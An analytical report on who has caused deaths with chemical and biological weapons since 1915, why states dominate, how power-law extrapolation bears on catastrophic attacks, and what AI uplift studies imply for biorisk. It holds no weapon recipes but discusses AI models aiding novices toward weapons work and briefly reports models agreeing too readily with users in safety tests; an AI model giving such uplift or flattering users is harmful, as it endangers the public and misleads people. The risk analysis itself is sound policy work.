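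According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Leitenberg argued that people had begun to call any use of biological weapons "bioterrorism", whoever was responsible, which made it easy to credit terrorists with the abilities of states. A combined total such as 2.9 million deaths can lead readers to the same mistake unless it separates deaths caused by states from those caused by non-state actors.

All these comparisons depend on how reliable the underlying cases are. Carus (2015), in *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, found that some supposed uses never happened and that the evidence for others is poor. False cases can inflate either side's death toll. Removing them would matter most for biological attacks since 1945, where a single doubtful epidemic can determine the result.

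### How many deaths would have to be missing?

States caused most of the deaths in every count that starts in 1915, whichever estimates one uses. The low estimate for states is about 24 times the high estimate for non-state attackers, or about 11 times without the First World War. Terrorism databases certainly miss some attacks, especially before 1990, but historians are unlikely to have overlooked the tens of thousands of deaths from terrorist or insurgent poisonings needed to close this gap.

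The results for the years since 1990 are much less certain. States probably caused more deaths, neither side clearly caused more injuries, and which side carried out more attacks depends on whether one accepts Ukraine's allegations.

Even the long-run result, a state share of 96 percent or more, covers only weapons and mass poisonings. It leaves out ordinary murders with chemical poisons, which nobody has counted. A little over 300 such deaths a year worldwide would match the low state total, and that number is not implausible. Matching the high state total would take about 1,700 a year. If these murders were included, states would clearly still account for most of the deaths only in the count that includes the gas chambers, because private poisoners would have had to kill about 25,000 people a year to match that total.

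## Why have states caused most of the deaths?

States have caused most of the deaths because a few governments wanted to poison or infect large numbers of people and had the power to keep doing it for years. Greater scientific skill did not always lead to more deaths. Japan killed thousands of people with crude biological weapons, while the United States and the Soviet Union built far more advanced ones and, as far as anyone knows, never used them.

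Four factors may explain why states have caused more deaths than non-state attackers. States have more trained staff, factories and money (capability). They also have aircraft and prisons, and their staff have little fear of arrest (opportunity). Some governments have had reasons, which few terrorists share, to poison people on a large scale (motive). Terrorists can usually achieve their aims with bombs and guns instead (substitutes).

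### Capability: factories and practical skill

Armies needed large amounts of chemical agent to kill people in battle. The main powers of the First World War made more than 200,000 tons, which is over two tons per death even on the high estimate. Iraq later made about 3,850 tonnes, or roughly 150 to 470 kilograms for each person it killed with chemical weapons. These figures include agent that the armies never used, but they suggest that a small workshop could not have made enough to cause so many deaths in the open air.

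States have also kept much of this capability to themselves. Zanders notes that governments carried out the final stages of production in facilities they owned or controlled, especially after the Second World War. Leitenberg found no evidence that any state had helped terrorists develop biological weapons.

For biological weapons, practical skill may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of a factory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that these weapons are slow, difficult and expensive to develop, and that programs have rarely achieved what their budgets would suggest. Her main reason is tacit knowledge, or know-how that people cannot fully put into words. She argues that documents leave out much of what a program's scientists knew, so governments and analysts are wrong when they assume, as they often do, that anyone with the right materials and documents could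 repeat the program's work.

Tacit knowledge takes several forms, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A scientist may be unaware of having habits that are essential to an experiment, so a colleague can learn them only by working alongside the scientist for a long time. A team also knows things that no single member knows, and this knowledge tends to disappear when the team splits up. Other knowledge lies in an organization's routines and how it divides work.

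Her best example is the Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk. It received samples and extensive instructions from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon, but its staff still could not make it. Scientists from the institute had to come and work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years of tests. The plant took five years to produce the weapon, which differed from the original.

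Skilled people also need an organization that lets them learn from each other. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley looks at conditions inside a program, such as management and how teams share work, and at outside conditions, such as money, foreign help and political support. Secrecy makes learning harder because it limits whom scientists can talk to, and it also encourages leaders to choose staff for loyalty. In an earlier article, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that small programs such as those of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo faced the same constraints as large ones.

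Critics of the book generally accept that biological weapons are hard to make but disagree about what counts as success. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) collects four reviews and her reply. One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, points out that killing many people may be easier than making a weapon that an army wants, because an army needs quick, predictable effects and has to protect its own troops. He thinks the Sverdlovsk leak could have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown toward the town, while the Soviet Union was still struggling to make a proper battlefield weapon.

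Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that Sverdlovsk was an accident with an agent still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. She defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, rather than "highly localized contamination". Of the five programs she studied in detail, she thinks only the American and Soviet ones produced such a weapon, and those of Iraq, South Africa and Aum did not. Hymans's figure of tens of thousands is speculative, because nobody knows how much anthrax escaped. But he is right that her definition requires more than the ability to kill dozens or even hundreds of people.

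Her five cases do not include Japan, which caused more than 98 percent of the deaths that states have caused with biological agents. Japan used infected fleas and contaminated water, which were crude weapons by later standards. Her argument is therefore a poor explanation for the deaths that have occurred, though it explains well why Aum's biological program failed and why nobody has carried out a much deadlier attack.

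Two other facts count against explaining the gap by capability. States are far better at chemistry and biology than they were in 1918, so if capability were the main cause, they should be killing more people with these weapons, but they are killing far fewer. Among non-state actors, most of the deadliest individual poisoners in the Maryland data had no known advanced education. Binder found that 54 of the 148 attackers and plotters whose schooling is known had some postgraduate education, but most of them did not kill large numbers.

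### Opportunity: aircraft, prisons and freedom from arrest

Governments can reach far more victims than most other attackers. Italy and Iraq used aircraft to spread gas over villages and towns. In the First World War, armies fired gas at enemies who stayed in nearby trenches for months. Unit 731 and the Nazi killing centers did not have to reach victims at a distance, because their victims were prisoners.

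Jonestown is good evidence that control over victims matters more than being a state. The Peoples Temple had no army or weapons program, but more people died at Jonestown in a day than in all the attacks in Binder's main file combined. The snack-shop owner near Nanjing likewise needed little more than access to his victims' food.

States can also continue after outsiders discover what they are doing. Iraq attacked Halabja two years after the Security Council had named it as a user of chemical weapons. *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons* (Quillen, 2026) describes how the Syrian government continued its chemical attacks despite two American presidents' efforts to deter them. Aum, by contrast, destroyed most of its chemical stocks after one newspaper article, because its members could go to prison.

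Most non-state groups also lack a place where they can work undisturbed. Philip Egert, another reviewer in the roundtable, suggests that a group such as Islamic State would struggle to get years of reliable electricity without attracting attention. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley partly agrees but notes that power shortages were common in the Soviet Union too. She thinks Aum's money and stable surroundings made it more like a state than most terrorist groups are. If so, Aum's failure with biological weapons suggests that time and a safe building are not enough to make them work.

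Aircraft don't guarantee mass casualties either, since most of the Syrian government's chemical attacks from the air killed few people or none. Almost every government has aircraft and prisons, yet few have used them to poison large numbers of people. Opportunity helps explain why a willing government can kill more people than a willing terrorist, but not why so few governments were willing.

### Motive: who wants to kill this way?

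In 2008 a US commission forecast that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, notes that the commission compared biological and nuclear weapons without considering chemical ones, and that a state had used chemical weapons by December 2012.

Terrorists have generally had little interest in chemical or biological agents. The 593 plots and attacks that Binder counted would make up about 0.3 percent of the more than 200,000 incidents in the Global Terrorism Database, although the two cover different years. Zanders found that people who used ordinary poisons and germs usually had a limited, immediate goal, as the cult in Oregon did.

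Even al-Qaeda was slow to take an interest in biological weapons. In a 1999 message that Leitenberg quotes, its second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had become aware of them only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Leitenberg takes this as evidence that American warnings encouraged terrorists to seek such weapons. The message supports that view, but a group that already wanted mass casualties might have sought them anyway.

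Some governments had stronger reasons than non-state actors to use chemical weapons. Germany hoped that chlorine would break the deadlock in the trenches, and Iraq used gas to stop Iranian offensives. These reasons fit the usual view among scholars that states seek chemical and biological weapons mainly because of foreign threats.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar, thinks this view leaves out an important motive. His theory of regime security, summarized in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013), holds that authoritarian governments may acquire or use these weapons because they fear coups, insurgencies or domestic rivals. Koblentz uses South Africa and Iraq as his main cases and points to Syria as a reason to take the theory seriously. Ignoring domestic threats, he argues, can lead other countries to choose the wrong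 strategies for deterring these governments; sanctions, for example, may matter little to a ruler who expects to die if he loses power.

Regime security explains a small part of the chemical deaths since 1915 but nearly all of the recent ones. Iraq's attacks on the Kurds and the Syrian attacks account for about 12 percent of the low estimate of total chemical warfare deaths and 5 percent of the high estimate. Since the Iran–Iraq War ended in 1988, however, almost everyone whom a state is known to have killed with chemical weapons was killed by their own government. The theory also fits data from 1970 to 2001, which show that rulers who deliberately weakened their armies to prevent coups were more likely to seek chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, apparently to make up for that weakness against foreign enemies.

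Some cases do not fit neatly into either the foreign or the domestic explanation. The attack on Halabja was part of both a foreign war and a campaign against an internal enemy. The Nazi gas chambers fit neither explanation well, because the regime was murdering people who posed no military threat to it. South Africa feared its internal opponents, but its program mainly supplied poisons for assassinations, and Hymans notes that it succeeded at this. Fear for a regime's survival therefore does not always lead to large-scale killing.

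Motive is not enough to cause mass casualties either. Aum and the group that poisoned bread near Nuremberg both wanted to, and neither came close. Ifri, a French research institute, argues that both states and non-state actors have lasting reasons to want chemical weapons, which can deter and terrorize enemies at home and abroad. That is another reason to doubt that states have killed more people simply because they were more willing to.

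### Substitutes: why not use a bomb?

A terrorist who wants to kill people usually has easier ways to do it than using chemical or biological weapons. Zanders describes the adoption of a new weapon as a series of obstacles, each of which takes time, money and people that the group could use elsewhere. Egert similarly argues that terrorists prefer simple methods with a large and immediate public effect.

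The best data come from plots that terrorists gave up. Binder counts 32 plots with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material that the plotters are known to have abandoned. In 12 of these, the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. One British couple planned to use ricin in 2016 but tried to make a bomb instead. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a plan for a chemical attack and tried to put a bomb on an airliner. When that failed, the cell returned to chemicals, and the authorities stopped it.

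These figures are suggestive, but we cannot use them to estimate how often terrorists choose bombs because poison is too difficult. The sample is small, and the plotters may have had other reasons to change their plans. We also cannot tell from the figures how many people switch in the other direction, as the Sydney cell did the second time. The true number of switches to bombs is probably higher than 12, because some successful bombers may have considered chemicals early on and abandoned the idea without telling anyone.

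The chlorine truck bombs in Iraq also support the argument, because the explosions apparently did nearly all of the killing. An insurgent who learned this had little reason to add chlorine if his aim was to kill.

The availability of bombs helps to explain why there have been so few large non-state poisonings, but it does not explain why states have killed more people with gas than non-state groups have. Armies have better conventional weapons than terrorists do, so having an alternative to gas should discourage states even more from using it. Some governments used gas anyway because it did things that explosives did not, such as reaching people in trenches and shelters or driving them into the open, where soldiers could shoot them.

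### Why most governments held back

Roughly 20 states have had confirmed or suspected biological weapons programs, but few used the weapons. Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of chemical weapons during the Second World War but did not use them against each other in battle. Any explanation for the deaths that states have caused must also explain this restraint.

Treaties have had some effect, but they did not stop the worst offenders. Italy, Egypt and Iraq had all joined the Geneva Protocol before they used gas in war. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after the Ghouta attack, and continued to attack people with chlorine. The Soviet Union expanded its biological program around the time it signed the treaty banning such programs.

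The Biological Weapons Convention may have made secret programs less effective more than it prevented them. In her reply to reviewers, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the treaty drove programs underground, where they cost more and did poorer science. The Soviet program grew far larger after the treaty, but in its last 20 years it failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered agents. Political interference and poor coordination, among other problems, also hampered the program, so it is hard to know how much of this failure was due to the treaty.

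Fear of retaliation fits the record of chemical attacks better. After 1918, governments mostly used gas on people who had little or no ability to retaliate with gas, including Ethiopians, Chinese soldiers, Yemeni villagers and Kurds. Germany also had a temporary advantage at Ypres in 1915, because the Allies had no gas ready. Once both sides were using it, fear of retaliation no longer stopped either of them.

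The fear of retaliation may be weaker with biological weapons, because an outbreak can look natural. Japan used germs against Soviet forces in 1939 and planned to use them against Americans on Saipan, although both opponents could have hit back. Iraq did not use its biological weapons in 1991, when it faced an American-led coalition with nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein may have feared retaliation, but we cannot be sure why he held back.

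Many commanders also doubted that these weapons would help them win. After nearly three decades, according to Egert, the United States could research, produce and test biological agents but had no weapon that suited its military doctrine. Nuclear weapons made biological ones seem less necessary. Chemical weapons lost some of their appeal after the 1991 Gulf War, which Zanders says seemed to show that new conventional weapons had made them obsolete. That May, President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would give up chemical weapons, even for retaliation, once the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

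Iraq evidently disagreed, since it worked hard to hide its weapons from inspectors. Chemical weapons are more attractive to a government with a weak army or a poorly protected enemy than to one that can win without them. This helps explain why the countries with the most advanced weapons mostly refrained from using them after 1945, while weaker governments used cruder ones.

### Which explanations matter most?

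Opportunity and large-scale production explain most of the difference between the number of people killed with chemical weapons by states and by non-state attackers. Islamic State is the best test of this because it was willing to use gas, held territory, made its own mustard and had help from a former Iraqi government specialist. It still killed few people with chemicals. It had no air force comparable to Iraq's or Syria's and no industry on the scale of Iraq's. Motive and restraint explain which governments used gas and when. The availability of other weapons probably reduced the number of non-state chemical attacks, though the 12 known cases are too few to show by how much.

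Motive and opportunity explain most of the deaths from biological weapons, because Japan was willing to infect people and controlled the places where many of them lived. But Japan's program caused almost all of those deaths, so there is no good way to tell whether motive or opportunity mattered more. Restraint is the main reason the much stronger Soviet and American programs killed so few people. The role of substitutes is harder to assess because few groups got far enough with biological weapons to face a serious choice between them and bombs.

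Practical skill explains few of the past biological deaths, but a lack of it probably prevented others. Aum Shinrikyo had the motive, the money and several years, yet the bacteria it released were harmless. Skill would matter even more in an attack much deadlier than Imperial Japan's, since even Iraq's government program never produced what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers a working biological weapon.

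## Can the past shares predict a much larger catastrophe?

The state share of 96 percent or more is weak evidence about who would cause a much larger catastrophe, because neither states nor non-state actors have yet carried out a single attack that killed anywhere near a million people. Halabja, one of the deadliest single attacks, killed at most about 5,000, so a million deaths would be at least 200 times as many. The Nazi gas chambers did kill on that scale, but over several years, and the victims were prisoners. A single attack of that size by a non-state actor could reverse the shares.

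### How one attack could reverse the ranking

Deaths from terrorism and war tend to have a heavy-tailed distribution, a pattern in which a few very large events can account for most of the total harm. Researchers often describe it with a power law:

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−a)

X is the number of people an attack kills, and P(X > x) is the probability that it kills more than x people. The exponent a determines how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger.

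*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses people's heights to show how strange a power-law distribution is. If American heights followed a power law with roughly the real average, 180 million people would be about 17 centimeters tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. The average height in a sample would depend mostly on whether the sample happened to include a giant. Shares of deaths likewise depend mostly on whether the record happens to include a very large event.

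The value of a matters enormously for large attacks. The table assumes that the power law holds from one death upward.

| Exponent a | How much rarer attacks ten times as deadly are | Chance that a fatal attack kills more than a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.4 | 25 times | 1 in 250 million |

When the exponent a is below 1, the death toll rises faster than the probability falls, so the rarest and largest attacks account for most of the expected deaths. When a is above 1, smaller attacks together account for more of them. Clauset and colleagues' results imply an exponent of about 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks of all kinds, but 0.5 for casualties in chemical and biological attacks.

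A single non-state attack would be enough to overturn the shares for all use since 1915, not counting the gas chambers.

| Hypothetical non-state attack | Lowest state share | Highest state share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 deaths | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| 1,000,000 deaths | 3.5% | 15.6% |

Something similar happened with conventional terrorism. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest terrorist event, and account for the vast majority of US terrorism deaths. Anyone who had ranked terrorist threats to Americans by past deaths on 10 September would have had to redo the ranking after the attacks.

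### What 110 years without such an attack can show

In the roughly 110 years since the chlorine attack at Ypres, nobody has deliberately killed a million people with a chemical or biological weapon, leaving aside the gas chambers. If such attacks occur independently at a constant yearly rate r, the probability of seeing none in 110 years is e^(−110r), which falls to 5 percent when 110r is about 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/110, or 2.7 percent a year.

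That bound is loose. The record is compatible with an annual rate close to zero, but also with one of 2.7 percent, which would make at least one such attack in a century more than 90 percent likely.

The bound is the same for states and non-state actors, since neither has carried out such an attack. If the true rate were 2 percent a year for states and 0.01 percent for non-state actors, the chance of 110 years without an attack by either would be 11 percent. Swapping the two rates gives the same chance, so we cannot infer from the lack of attacks which group is more dangerous.

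Someone could object that the killing at Auschwitz, where about a million Jews died, should count as a single event attributed to a state. That would be a reason to expect more mass murder by governments that control their victims, but it is much weaker evidence about a pathogen released among people who are free to move, seek treatment and avoid one another.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, especially for non-state actors. A terrorist in 1920 had no realistic way to start a pandemic, so the early years are weak evidence about terrorists today. If only the last 30 years are relevant, the upper bound rises to 10 percent a year. Even if the 1977 influenza or COVID-19 came from research, neither would count as a deliberate attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says informed people still disagree partly because there has been no attack on the feared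 scale.

### Extending the curve from small attacks

Another approach estimates the chance of large attacks from the record of smaller ones. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested this on a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist events from 1968 to 2007. They removed the September 11 attacks, repeatedly drew random samples from the remaining events, and fitted a curve to the larger events in each sample. They then used the curves to calculate the chance of at least one event as deadly as September 11 over the whole period. They put that chance at 11 to 35 percent, so the attacks were not a statistical outlier.

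In a 2014 rejoinder, Clauset and Woodard suggested that the regular pattern in terrorist deaths might allow accurate estimates for large attacks from data on much smaller ones. Their result is decent evidence for that view, but it involved an event only about six times larger than the next largest. They also found that two other curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, fitted the data about as well as the power law, and such curves can give very different estimates for attacks larger than any in the data.

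In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie went much further and estimated how likely biological weapons were to cause human extinction. They needed the estimate to judge whether preventing extinction would be a good use of money. They began with an informal survey at a 2008 conference, whose participants gave a median estimate of 2 percent for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. They considered those answers subjective and unreliable, so they added rough calculations of their own.

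| Starting point | Main assumptions | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Research on pathogens that could cause pandemics | 0.016% to 0.8% yearly chance of a pandemic; 1 in 10,000 such pandemics causes extinction | 0.016 to 0.8 in a million |
| Terrorism | Exponent of 0.5; one attack a year; 10% of attacks that kill over 5 billion lead to extinction | 1.4 in a million |
| War | Exponent of 0.41; one new war every two years; biological weapons cause 10% of wars with over 5 billion deaths; 10% of those lead to extinction | 0.5 in a million |

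The assumed chance that any one attack kills more than five billion people is five billion raised to the power of −0.5, or about 0.000014. Multiplying this by one attack a year and then by 10 percent gives the terrorism figure of 1.4 in a million.

Their paper also shows how the ranking of warfare and terrorism can change with the size of the event. For smaller events, they assumed that each century would have 100 biological crimes or terrorist incidents with 1 to 10 deaths each, ten acts of biological warfare with 100 to 1,000 deaths each, and one act of biological warfare with 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. On those figures, warfare would cause about 99 percent of the expected deaths. But they estimate that the risk of extinction from terrorism is almost three times the risk from war.

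### Why the extinction estimates are so weak

The terrorism exponent of 0.5 matches the one Clauset and colleagues obtained for chemical and biological attacks, which has serious problems. Their estimate uses only 19 events and counts the injured as well as the dead. The largest event, with 5,012 casualties, is the Tokyo subway attack, in which 13 people died within two years. Clauset and colleagues warned that the casualty figure was too high. A sarin attack is also poor evidence about a pandemic, and going from 5,012 casualties to five billion deaths extends the curve by a factor of about a million.

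Small changes in the exponent have huge effects when the estimate is extrapolated that far. Clauset and colleagues gave the exponent a standard error of 0.2. An exponent of 0.3 would raise the yearly chance of extinction from terrorism to about 120 in a million, while 0.7 would lower it to about 0.016 in a million. The lower figure is well below the estimate for war, so it is uncertain even whether terrorism or war is more likely to cause extinction.

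In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) writes that power-law estimates of extinction from biological causes face "substantial difficulties" and that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support for theirs. He also notes that their figures are far lower than some other prominent estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 by 2100. That is more than 200 times the terrorism figure in the table when that figure is summed over a century.

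Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledged most of the uncertainty, calling the method a "naive" extrapolation and saying their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. But they argued that uncertainty should not reassure us when a risk seems tiny, because the estimate could be too low by much more than it could be too high. This is a reasonable argument for taking the total risk seriously, but it does not help rank states against non-state actors, since it applies to both.

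### Technology changes the rate

Extrapolating from past attacks assumes that attackers' abilities will stay roughly the same. Millett and Snyder-Beattie left technological change out of their calculations even though they considered it the main source of future risk. Better vaccines and disease surveillance could make a catastrophe less likely, while cheaper and easier biotechnology could make one more likely and would probably not help all attackers equally.

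In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modeled whether a successful attack is more likely to come from many weak attackers or a few powerful ones. Attackers in their model have to complete a series of steps, and more powerful attackers are more likely to succeed at each. They concluded that a successful attacker would probably be a powerful one, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source.

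An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a state laboratory has a 90 percent chance of completing each step, an amateur has a 10 percent chance, and there are 1,000 amateurs for every laboratory that tries. If an attack takes five steps, the laboratory has a 59 percent chance of success, and the amateurs together can expect 0.01 successes. If it takes two steps, the laboratory's chance rises to 81 percent, but the amateurs can expect ten successes, so they become the larger source of successful attacks without any change in motives.

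The blog post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* assigns most catastrophic biological risk to non-state actors. It attributes the small harm from past bioterrorism mainly to technological limits, and argues that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. It also attributes more than 80 percent of the risk from state programs to accidental or unauthorized releases. These are opinions, which the author says rely on "vibes and heuristics".

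Removing some steps may not be enough if a very hard one remains. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (2011) reports that even virologists familiar with the methods found a well-known synthesis of poliovirus difficult and slow to repeat. The paper suggests that terrorists may therefore prefer simpler methods. If so, new technology could increase the number of small attacks without making a catastrophe much more likely.

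### Past weapons hardly spread

The deadliest weapons in the record mostly harmed only the people they reached directly. The main exception is Japan's plague attacks, which caused some secondary spread.

Killing more people with an agent that isn't contagious generally takes more of it. At Iraq's ratio of chemical agent made to people killed, a million deaths would require 150,000 to 470,000 tonnes, at least 39 times what Iraq produced. The ratio is crude, but it suggests that chemical attacks in the open reach a practical limit long before a million deaths.

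A contagious disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed. If every patient infects two others, one case leads to more than a million new cases in the 20th round of infection. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, and the smallpox outbreak at Aralsk ended after ten cases. Still, the 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people, and smallpox may have killed ten times as many during the 20th century. These natural epidemics are better evidence than the chemical attacks at Ypres or Halabja of how many people a contagious weapon could kill, but they don't show who would use one.

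Contagion may also change who is willing to attack. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* notes that a government might avoid a weapon that could infect its own people, and that state programs have been more interested in agents that are not contagious. The Soviet Union's work on smallpox is a major exception. A group that wanted to kill indiscriminately would have less reason to avoid a contagious weapon.

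### What history still constrains

History is still useful for judging claims about motive. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give three examples of groups that favored killing most or all of humanity: Aum Shinrikyo, an environmental group called R.I.S.E. and the Gaia Liberation Front. Of these, only Aum is known to have released germs. Thorstad says even Aum did not seek to destroy humanity. Asahara taught at one stage that his followers would survive the apocalypse, which fits Thorstad's view, but an attacker can want to kill a million people without wanting to kill everyone. Few groups have wanted to kill most or all of humanity, whether or not Aum is counted. Anyone who forecasts many more needs to explain why there have been so few.

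The record also limits what can be claimed about attackers' competence. Thorstad quotes an expert who concluded that after 20 years the Soviet program had not produced a biological weapon that would change the outcome of a battle, though that is a demanding test. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, asks whether an angry loner with a high school degree could make an agent, handle it safely, transport it and release it effectively without telling anyone. Someone who learned how to make the agent would still face the other problems.

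Counting past failures gives much weaker evidence than examining why attackers failed. Leitenberg identified four significant non-state biological attempts. Even if all four had aimed at mass killing, four failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 53 percent. The details of Aum's program are more informative because they show that a rich, determined group failed to obtain a dangerous strain.

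Past attacks can also rule out some forecasts. With an exponent of 0.5, about one biological attack in ten should kill more than 100 people. At one attack a year, there should have been about four attacks that deadly between 1972 and 2014, but no non-state biological attack in those years killed anywhere near 100 people. The chance of seeing none would have been about 1 in 70. Part of the problem is that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's rate of one attack a year includes hoaxes and harmless attacks. Counting only the two fatal cases in their data, which cover more than 40 years, would cut their terrorism estimate to about a twentieth of its size, well below their estimate for war.

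This correction applies only to attackers with roughly the abilities of past ones. A commenter on Thorstad's post noted that amateur biology in 2085 could be much more dangerous than in 2023, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of this yet. Evidence about motive should stay useful longer than evidence about competence, because new tools can make an attack easier without making more people want to carry one out.

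## What does the record imply for AI-enabled catastrophic risk?

The record does not show which attackers would cause most of the harm that AI adds. States have caused most of the deaths from chemical and biological weapons since 1915, but it is doubtful that AI-enabled harm will follow the same pattern. AI may help some attackers much more than others, and those attackers may not be the ones who have killed the most people so far.

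### Past harm, future harm and AI-added harm

"AI-enabled harm" can mean all the harm that attackers do once they have AI, or only the harm that AI adds. States could account for a large share of the total but a small share of the added harm, and neither share has to match their share of past deaths.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that expected deaths without AI would be 900 from states and 10 from non-state actors. Suppose also that AI adds 5 percent to the harm from states, which already have most of what they need, and multiplies the harm from non-state actors by ten.

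| | Without AI | With AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 900 | 945 | 45 |
| Non-state actors | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 910 | 1,045 | 135 |
| Non-state share | 1% | 10% | 67% |

Non-state actors cause two-thirds of the AI-added harm but only about a tenth of the total. A government trying to reduce total deaths from these weapons should still worry mainly about other governments. A developer deciding whether to release a model should worry more about non-state actors, because its decision affects only the AI-added harm.

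The same calculation works for any numbers. Let S and N be the expected deaths from states and non-state actors without AI, and let s and n be the proportional increases that AI causes (0.05 and 9 in the example):

State share of AI-added harm = (S × s) / (S × s + N × n)

If s and n are equal, states' share of the AI-added harm is the same as their share of harm without AI. Non-state actors cause most of the AI-added harm whenever n/s is greater than S/N. In the example, n/s is 180 and S/N is 90.

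Past deaths give a rough idea of S/N, but they are a poor guide to attacks much larger than any so far. Since 1915, states have killed 24 to 290 times as many people as non-state actors, excluding deaths in the gas chambers. On that baseline, non-state actors would cause most of the AI-added deaths only if AI increased non-state harm by a far larger proportion than state harm. Since 1990, however, the ratio has been about 0.5 to 3. If the recent figures are the better baseline, a proportional increase in non-state harm three times that in state harm would be enough.

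The answer also depends heavily on how much AI helps states and non-state actors. If AI increased state harm by 10 percent instead of 5, each group would cause half of the added deaths. If AI multiplied non-state harm by only 1.4, non-state actors would cause four added deaths, and states would cause 92 percent of the total added deaths.

### How much does AI help novices?

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the best available chatbots (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.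 The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four people with chatbots (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). At growing cells, 68.8 percent of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, but chance could explain the difference. The chatbot group also tended to get further through each task before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

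This is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but weak evidence against a moderate one. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of the chatbot group and 12 percent of the other group to finish, so they overestimated both how many participants would finish and how much AI would help.

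A real attack would also require steps that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. AI could help with these too, and small gains could multiply. If AI raised the chance of success 1.4-fold at each of five independent steps, overall success would be more than five times as likely. But the trial showed no sign of this. Its pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks was a 1.3-fold gain, slightly less than the estimate for a single task.

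Chatbots help novices much more when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95 percent range from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with chatbots also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, though the experts had no chatbots and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

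The two studies are compatible. A chatbot can supply knowledge that a novice lacks, but a written answer is less useful to someone who can't tell whether the cells in a dish look healthy. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because videos show what to do. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots alone often scored higher than novices using them. People may therefore get more out of chatbots as they learn to use them, even if the chatbots do not improve.

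Models have also improved since the laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst that AI could do. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That judgment did not measure how many novices would succeed, and no published trial has repeated the laboratory experiment with models from 2026.

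### Does AI help skilled attackers and states?

There is much less evidence about people who already have relevant skills. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, excluded such people from a large study by Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights. They argue that experts can already plan an attack without AI, so testing them would confuse existing ability with uplift. Their other reason is that developers want to know whether a model creates new attackers.

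The first reason is weak, because an experiment can compare experts with and without AI, just as it can for novices. According to Gupta and colleagues, OpenAI did this in 2024 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit. The second reason makes sense only if novices are the only worry, because someone who could already carry out an attack might use AI to do it faster or on a larger scale, and that additional harm also counts as AI-added.

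Experts may gain more than novices in some ways, because they can ask better questions and recognize wrong answers. Transformer reports that in safety tests by Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices by agreeing with them too readily and leaving out detail. Faster research would help a government program, and also a scientist acting alone.

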